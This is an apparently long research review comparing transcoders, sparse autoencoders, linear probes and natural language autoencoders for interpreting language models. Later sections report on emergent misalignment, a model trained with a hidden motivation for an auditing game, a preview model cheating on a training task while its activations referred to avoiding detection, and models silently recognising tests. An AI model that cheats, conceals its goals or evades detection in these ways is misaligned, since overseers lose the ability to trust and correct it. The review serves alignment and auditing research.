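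Still, the test suits transcoders unusually well. Like a transcoder, the block is a wide, sparse network with one hidden layer. An ordinary MLP block uses many neurons at once, so it may have no exact sparse version. The model is also tiny, with five layers and a 256-dimensional stream, and it was trained only on simple children's stories. Even the transcoder's average of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, far from an exact match.

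### The missing comparison with the residual stream

Both *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* and *Sparse Transformer* trained their autoencoders on MLP outputs. Their results therefore give good reason to prefer a transcoder for studying an MLP block, but they don't show that transcoders are better than autoencoders trained on the residual stream.

Dunefsky and colleagues came closest to testing the two methods against each other. They trained an autoencoder on the inputs of an MLP block in Pythia-410M, which are the residual-stream vectors after normalization. They examined 50 random latents from this autoencoder and 50 from a transcoder for the same block, without knowing which latents came from which.

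| Judgement | Transcoder | Autoencoder on MLP inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. A clearer difference was that 16 of the autoencoder's interpretable latents seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context, compared with six of the transcoder's. This fits the two training objectives, because an autoencoder has to preserve the identity of the current token even if the block doesn't need it. But the researchers looked only at the texts that activated each latent most strongly, and at only one layer.

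*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) traces how Gemma 2 2B answers a question about the winner of Germany's basketball league in different years, once with transcoders and once with autoencoders for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. Both found overlapping latents for time in the higher layers, but the autoencoder circuit had no nodes in layers 4 to 7, where the transcoders had found several. The comparison covers only one question, so the result may not be typical.

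Gemma Scope 2 would suit a larger comparison because it includes both autoencoders and transcoders for every layer, but McDougall and colleagues don't compare the two directly. They report that residual-stream autoencoders raise the model's loss more than autoencoders for MLP or attention outputs, even though all three leave a similar share of the variation unexplained. This is probably because replacing the stream disturbs everything that earlier blocks have written to it, whereas replacing one block's output leaves the rest of the stream intact. A transcoder also replaces only one block's output, so a smaller rise in loss wouldn't show that its latents are better than those of a residual-stream autoencoder.

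Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose suggest turning a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder" by adding the identity matrix to W_skip. The transcoder then predicts the stream after the block, x + MLP(x), instead of the block's output alone. But x still passes through the skip connection without being broken into latents. If an earlier attention block has copied a name into the stream and the current MLP block ignores it, the name will be in the prediction but won't activate any latent.

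They also recommend that anyone training several dictionaries consider transcoders, because autoencoders at neighbouring layers of the stream learn many of the same features. This is a reasonable argument about efficiency, but a residual-stream autoencoder can still find features that a transcoder isn't trained to represent.

### Neurons inside transcoders

An accurate transcoder may not compute its output the same way the MLP block does. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this on 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Shabalin also worked on the 2025 study that favoured transcoders.

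They found that many transcoder latents are close copies of single neurons. They counted a latent as a copy if its encoder row and decoder direction both had cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron, treating each neuron's two poles separately. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, copies made up 6% of the dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 27-billion-parameter model. These copies accounted for 58% and 83% of all latent activations, respectively, because they are active much more often than other latents. Copies were rare in early layers.

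The researchers then compared how a transcoder and the original block respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. The copies of neurons alone scored just as high, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. The other latents therefore help reproduce the block's output but contribute little to reproducing its response to small changes.

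Retraining with a different random seed gave a similar result. In a dictionary of about 32,000 latents, 9,800 reappeared in a second run, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. In a dictionary of a million latents, only 22,000 reappeared. The block has 20,480 neuron poles, so the larger dictionary had few stable latents beyond what one could get by reading the neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly outperformed neurons when weak neuron activations were set to zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski confirmed this for unmodified neurons. But when they added a single trained matrix to correct the output of the remaining neurons, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original predictions than they did with transcoders. The transcoders still reconstructed the block's output vector more accurately, which suggests that some of what they reconstruct hardly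 affects the model's predictions.

Transcoder latents detected very specific concepts better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the latent or neuron that best detected the phrase and checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. The text contained the phrase in 76% of cases with a transcoder and in almost none with neurons. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases as separate features.

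These findings weaken the claim that transcoders replace unreadable neurons with the model's true units. The study didn't examine residual-stream autoencoders, so it doesn't show that they are more faithful.

### What each option costs

A single transcoder takes about as much compute to train as a single autoencoder. If both have m latents and the stream has d dimensions, each has an encoder and a decoder with dm weights apiece, for a total of 2dm. A skip connection adds d² weights. Training the transcoder also requires storing two vectors per token, the block's input and its output, instead of the autoencoder's one.

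The difference comes from the number of dictionaries needed to answer a question. Tracing a computation through the whole model requires a transcoder at every layer. A cross-layer transcoder for a 26-layer model needs 26 encoders but 351 decoders, because the latents at layer 1 need 26 decoders, those at layer 2 need 25, and so on. The last column shows the number of weights for Gemma-2-2B (26 layers, 2,304 dimensions) with 16,384 latents per layer.

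| Option | Encoders | Decoders | Weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder at one layer | 1 | 1 | 2dm | 75 million |
| Transcoder at every layer | 26 | 26 | 52dm | 2.0 billion |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 26 | 351 | 377dm | 14.2 billion |

An autoencoder at every layer would take as much compute as the per-layer transcoders, so the method uses less compute because it covers only one place in the model, not because of the autoencoder's objective.

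Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B with 2 million latents would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations to train on a billion tokens, or about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. An autoencoder at one layer, with as many latents as the transcoder has per layer, would need about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 180 times fewer. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take 3,844 hours.

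Comparing dictionaries with equal numbers of latents makes cross-layer transcoders look worse than they are. They need fewer latents in total, and Ameisen and colleagues found them at least as good as per-layer transcoders at equal training cost. But they are harder to train on large models. McDougall and colleagues provide them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented the tracing method, and one public library for it used per-layer transcoders in its first release.

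Transcoders are also hard to apply to mixture-of-experts models because the layers of these models have so many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, which in practice rules them out for these models.

### Matching the tool to the question

A residual-stream autoencoder at one layer is the better choice for finding out which concepts a model represents at some point in a text, because its single dictionary covers what every earlier block has written to the stream.

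To find out how the model got from a prompt to an answer, researchers need to follow the steps between layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes autoencoders as tools for inspecting individual layers and transcoders as tools for analysing multi-step behaviour.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives a good example of a question that calls for tracing. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" before "accountant", so its choice of article has to depend on a noun it hasn't written yet. An autoencoder might reveal an "accountant" latent before the article is written, but that wouldn't show that the latent influenced the choice of "an".

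Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters to trace a path from "accountant" latents, through latents that promote "a" or "an", to the output. They needed this trace to know which steps to test. Setting the latents for the planned noun to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these latents by five made "an" much more likely. Both effects were far weaker when the researchers held all other latents fixed, so they depended largely on the intermediate steps.

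For a question about a single MLP block, especially in a later layer, it makes sense to look at the neurons first, since many of the transcoder's most active latents may be copies of them.

Researchers can also combine the two tools. A residual-stream latent's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, so it can be the endpoint of a trace, just as a transcoder latent can. Someone who finds an unexpected latent at layer 12 could train transcoders only for the layers up to that point and use them to investigate what activates it.

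## What the method has discovered, and when simpler tools do better

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are powerful tools for finding unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Acting on a known concept, such as harmful intent, means detecting it in a model's activations or making the model express it. Researchers look for unknown concepts when a model behaves in a puzzling way and they don't know which concept would explain it.

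"Unknown" here means only that the researcher can't name the answer in advance. For example, someone who asks what makes people click on headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it makes people click.

Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for can use more direct tools. One is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activation vectors from labelled examples. A probe can use all the information in the vector, whereas a classifier that uses latents has only what the autoencoder preserved. Similarly, a user who wants a chatbot to talk about a concept can simply ask it to. But probes and prompts both require a concept to start from. A dictionary supplies a list of candidates that is varied enough to be useful and short enough to search.

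Mistakes also matter less in a search. A latent for protests that misses half the headlines about protests is a bad detector. But if it leads a researcher to suspect that such headlines get more clicks, the researcher can label the headlines and test the idea without the latent.

### Detecting a named concept

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text, took the activation vector at the last token in layer 20, and trained five ordinary types of classifier on these vectors. For comparison, they trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that use only 16 or 128 of the autoencoder's latents.

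With enough autoencoders to choose from, one will beat the ordinary methods on some test by luck. The researchers therefore simulated the choice a user would face. For each task, they picked the ordinary method that did best on one set of examples and measured its accuracy on another. They then repeated this with the latent-based classifiers as additional options. If latents are useful, adding them should raise the accuracy on the second set.

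With plenty of training data, the procedure chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. The researchers then tested conditions where they expected a short list of meaningful latents to help. They used as few as two training examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or randomly mislabeled up to half of the examples. On average, latents didn't improve the results in any of these conditions.

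Latents also often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts. Karne found similar gaps between languages in latents for Gemma 3.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents on a single dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which latents performed better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% once the comparison included a probe that learns which tokens to focus on.

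One reader commented on the researchers' post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that even a perfect dictionary might do worse than an ordinary probe. When a task depends on many basic features, the probe can combine all of them, whereas a classifier limited to 16 latents has to leave some out. The reader also thought it unfair to use one layer for every task, since the model might represent some concepts more simply at other layers. Someone replied that this could favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference. They also agreed that the results matter little to someone who wants autoencoders only for discovery.

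### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task with an obvious practical use, detecting user prompts with harmful intent. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (text meant to get round a model's safety training). The main test used datasets and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

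They expected latents to do well on the new jailbreaks. A probe can pick up any accidental pattern in its training data, whereas a few meaningful latents should capture only the important concepts. The results were the opposite:

- A linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, on the same scale as before.
- The best single latent couldn't even separate the training examples well.
- About 20 latents together fitted the training data, but they were clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts.
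- Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. On the new prompts, these probes scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes on the original activations, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information, which explains part of the failure. The model may also not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no latent for it. The researchers couldn't tell how much each possible cause contributed.

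After these and other negative results, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It concluded that they were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably put too much effort into them, but it still expected them to help with investigating unexplained failures.

### Steering towards a named concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts. It took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of latents for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 chat models. GPT-4o mini wrote examples for each concept, giving the methods that need training data 144 labelled texts per concept.

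To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it bring the concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

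| Method | Detection (1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means takes the average activation vector on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It doesn't require training a dictionary, yet it beat sparse autoencoder latents at both tasks.

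For detection, most of the latents' disadvantage came from choosing the wrong latent. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to choose one, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as for counting words. This suggests that the descriptions were poor, which they acknowledge. But it also means that a user needs labelled examples to choose a good detector, and could use them to train a probe instead.

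Better detectors weren't better for steering, as the last row shows. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* therefore selects latents by their effect on the output. The method amplifies a latent while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checks whether the tokens the latent should promote become more likely. The table compares steering scores on Gemma 2 9B.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
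| Latents in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents in the new study, without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents in the new study, strongest effects only | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement appeared before any selection, so that part must come from other differences between the two studies. The selection also removes concepts whose latent has little effect on the output, so it doesn't help a user who needs one of them. The new average leaves these concepts out, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500.

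*Steering LLMs?* has the same limitation. The researchers labelled latents by comparing their activity with the tags users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best latent-tag matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting also improved with the new, simpler labels, and still did better than steering. The researchers describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in an experiment.

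Other work confirms that the choice of latent matters. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), a method for selecting latents raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best set for steering, partly because a concept can be split across related latents. AxBench therefore underestimated what latents can do, but none of these results gives a reason to use latents instead of a prompt when the user can already name the concept.

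### Finding patterns in text

Peng and colleagues give two main examples of successful discovery. One is a method that some of them developed for finding out what makes texts succeed or fail. It trains an autoencoder on vectors that summarise whole texts, such as headlines, and selects the latents that best predict an outcome, such as the number of clicks. A language model then describes each latent, and each description is a hypothesis to test. The method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model for ideas directly or using older methods based on topics and phrases. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

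The same approach showed that, in data developers use to train chatbots, people who compared pairs of answers often preferred toxic ones and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability.

The paper's other main example is Anthropic's work on how Claude plans rhymes and adds numbers. That work used transcoders, and the headline study used summaries of whole texts, so neither used an autoencoder trained on a language model's residual stream. Both examples support learned dictionaries in general more than they support residual-stream autoencoders.

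Smith and colleagues made a small discovery with residual-stream latents while preparing their data on harmful intent. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so a classifier could have separated the two groups by detecting question marks. They corrected the data before training the probes. The linear probe outperformed the autoencoder, but its excellent score depended partly on this correction.

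Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find similar problems in two public datasets, then found the same problems without them. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, for example, the AI text more often ended in a full stop. When they applied an ordinary probe to 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw. Latents made the search easier, since websites already show what activates them. They may also reveal more, because a probe combines everything it has learned into one direction. If the accidental pattern is the second or third most important part of that combination, someone looking at the probe's strongest examples could miss it.

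### The personas behind emergent misalignment

A more important discovery concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws. OpenAI's researchers got the same effect with incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and running a Ponzi scheme.

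Nothing about faulty car advice explains why a model would recommend robbing a bank. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers looked for the connection with an autoencoder at the middle layer of GPT-4o:

1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and recorded the average activation of each of 2.1 million latents.
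2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had increased, averaged over nine fine-tuned models, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents. They kept the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving at most 10% of its answers incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activated these ten latents and looked at which output tokens each one promoted.

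Several of the ten latents corresponded to types of character. The most influential, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent, was active in every misaligned model they examined. This suggests that the bad advice had strengthened the model's existing representation of such a character, which also brought out the character's other habits.

The first steering test can't confirm the result by itself, because the researchers used it to choose the latents. Better evidence is that steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction reduced misalignment, and that the latents worked across models trained on different kinds of bad advice. Some of the 2.1 million candidates will look relevant by chance, as Korznikov and colleagues' random controls showed for detection, but chance is unlikely to produce such consistent effects.

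Someone could have guessed part of this explanation by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers, and after researchers rewarded it for bad answers, that reasoning sometimes named personas such as "AntiGPT" or "bad boy". Subtracting the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's would probably also have given a direction that controls misalignment, but it wouldn't have broken the change into pieces that people could read, as the autoencoder did. Repairing the model didn't require an autoencoder. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

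*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reused the method in several subject areas. For each area, it selected the 200 latents with the largest increases. People then chose among these by their descriptions, giving priority to those about jailbreaks, deception, harmful content or a mocking tone. These choices draw on earlier studies' findings, so the method was partly searching for a known concept.

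### Auditing a model before release

Developers also look for unknown problems before they release a model. Anthropic's June 2026 update describes how its researchers use autoencoders for this. They start with transcripts in which a model behaves in a worrying way and identify the important latents active there. Some of these represent general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The researchers can then use such a latent to monitor other transcripts, or include it in an attribution graph to study what caused the behaviour.

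Any token-level autoencoder produces so many activations that reading through them is difficult. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model in early 2026, the researchers isolated groups of relevant latents with contrastive prompts, which differ mainly in the behaviour of interest. Anthropic says that such workarounds had "varying degrees of success" and that studying transcripts this way remained unwieldy.

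Contrastive prompts also require some idea of what to look for. With such prompts, a researcher could build a detector from a difference in means, without a dictionary. The latents break that difference into describable parts, which helps explain the behaviour but may not be necessary for detecting it. The June update doesn't give an example from the Opus 4.6 audit of a problem that only the latents revealed.

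### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a tool that replaces the list of latents with a written explanation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training it with three copies of the same language model:

1. The first copy, which stays fixed, reads ordinary text and supplies an activation vector. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the vectors come from the residual stream.
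2. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives the vector and writes an explanation of it.
3. The third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to produce the original vector.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer and the reconstructor together, and rewards them when the reconstructed vector is close to the original.

Like a sparse autoencoder, the tool needs no labels and learns by reconstruction. But it passes information from one half to the other as a passage of text, whereas a sparse autoencoder uses a small set of active latents, which someone must then interpret.

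Anthropic tested the tool in an auditing game. It had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor had to identify that motivation. In earlier experiments, some interpretability tools had enabled auditors to win, but only by helping them trace the behaviour to the training data that caused it.

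This time, the auditor also had to try without access to that data. It found the motivation in 12 to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. The experiment included sparse autoencoders, and the researchers had trained both kinds of autoencoder on generic text.

This result is a problem for Peng and colleagues' argument. A dictionary should help find an unknown concept such as a hidden motivation, yet the older tools hardly helped without the training data. This is only one artificial case, and the new tool also failed most of the time. Still, the result shows that a sparse autoencoder isn't necessarily the right choice just because the concept isn't known in advance.

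Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the autoencoders' explanations helped researchers find the training data responsible. When Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the explanations referred to ways of avoiding detection.

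Other findings concern whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the explanations mentioned being tested in 16% of cases, although Claude never wrote this in its answers. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations with users. If the explanations are right, researchers can't rule out this awareness just by reading a model's output.

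The explanations can be wrong. One explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text, but the phrase wasn't there. Anyone can check such a claim against the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true statements, so a false sentence can remain if it doesn't make the reconstruction worse. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation that the text looks like a test, even if the original model never drew that conclusion.

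Researchers can test a latent's description on hundreds of new texts, but they can't test the verbalizer's explanations this way because each one applies to a single activation. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across explanations and tries to confirm them with independent methods.

The tool also takes a lot of computation, because each explanation is hundreds of tokens long and each token requires a pass through a full copy of the model. For a model like Gemma 3 27B, a 300-token explanation would take about 300 times as much computation as processing one token normally, and roughly 1,500 times as much as running the encoder of a sparse autoencoder with a million latents. Anthropic considers it impractical to explain every token of a long transcript or to use the tool for large-scale monitoring during training. A sparse autoencoder can cover much more text and identify the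 few tokens that merit an explanation.

### What the laboratories use

Judging by the companies' public statements, sparse autoencoders have a limited role, mostly in research and auditing. In June 2026, Anthropic still called them a valuable tool for describing safety-relevant behaviour and was working to reduce the number of latents that people have to read. It also plans to keep using natural language autoencoders in its audits and is trying to make them cheaper and more reliable.

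Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend linear probes for monitoring known risks, because they need little compute and did nearly perfectly in the team's tests. The team nevertheless later released Gemma Scope 2. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers proposed using latents as an early warning during training, since the toxic persona latent sometimes indicated misalignment before their tests of the model's answers did. The proposal was based on experiments and does not describe how OpenAI checks its products.
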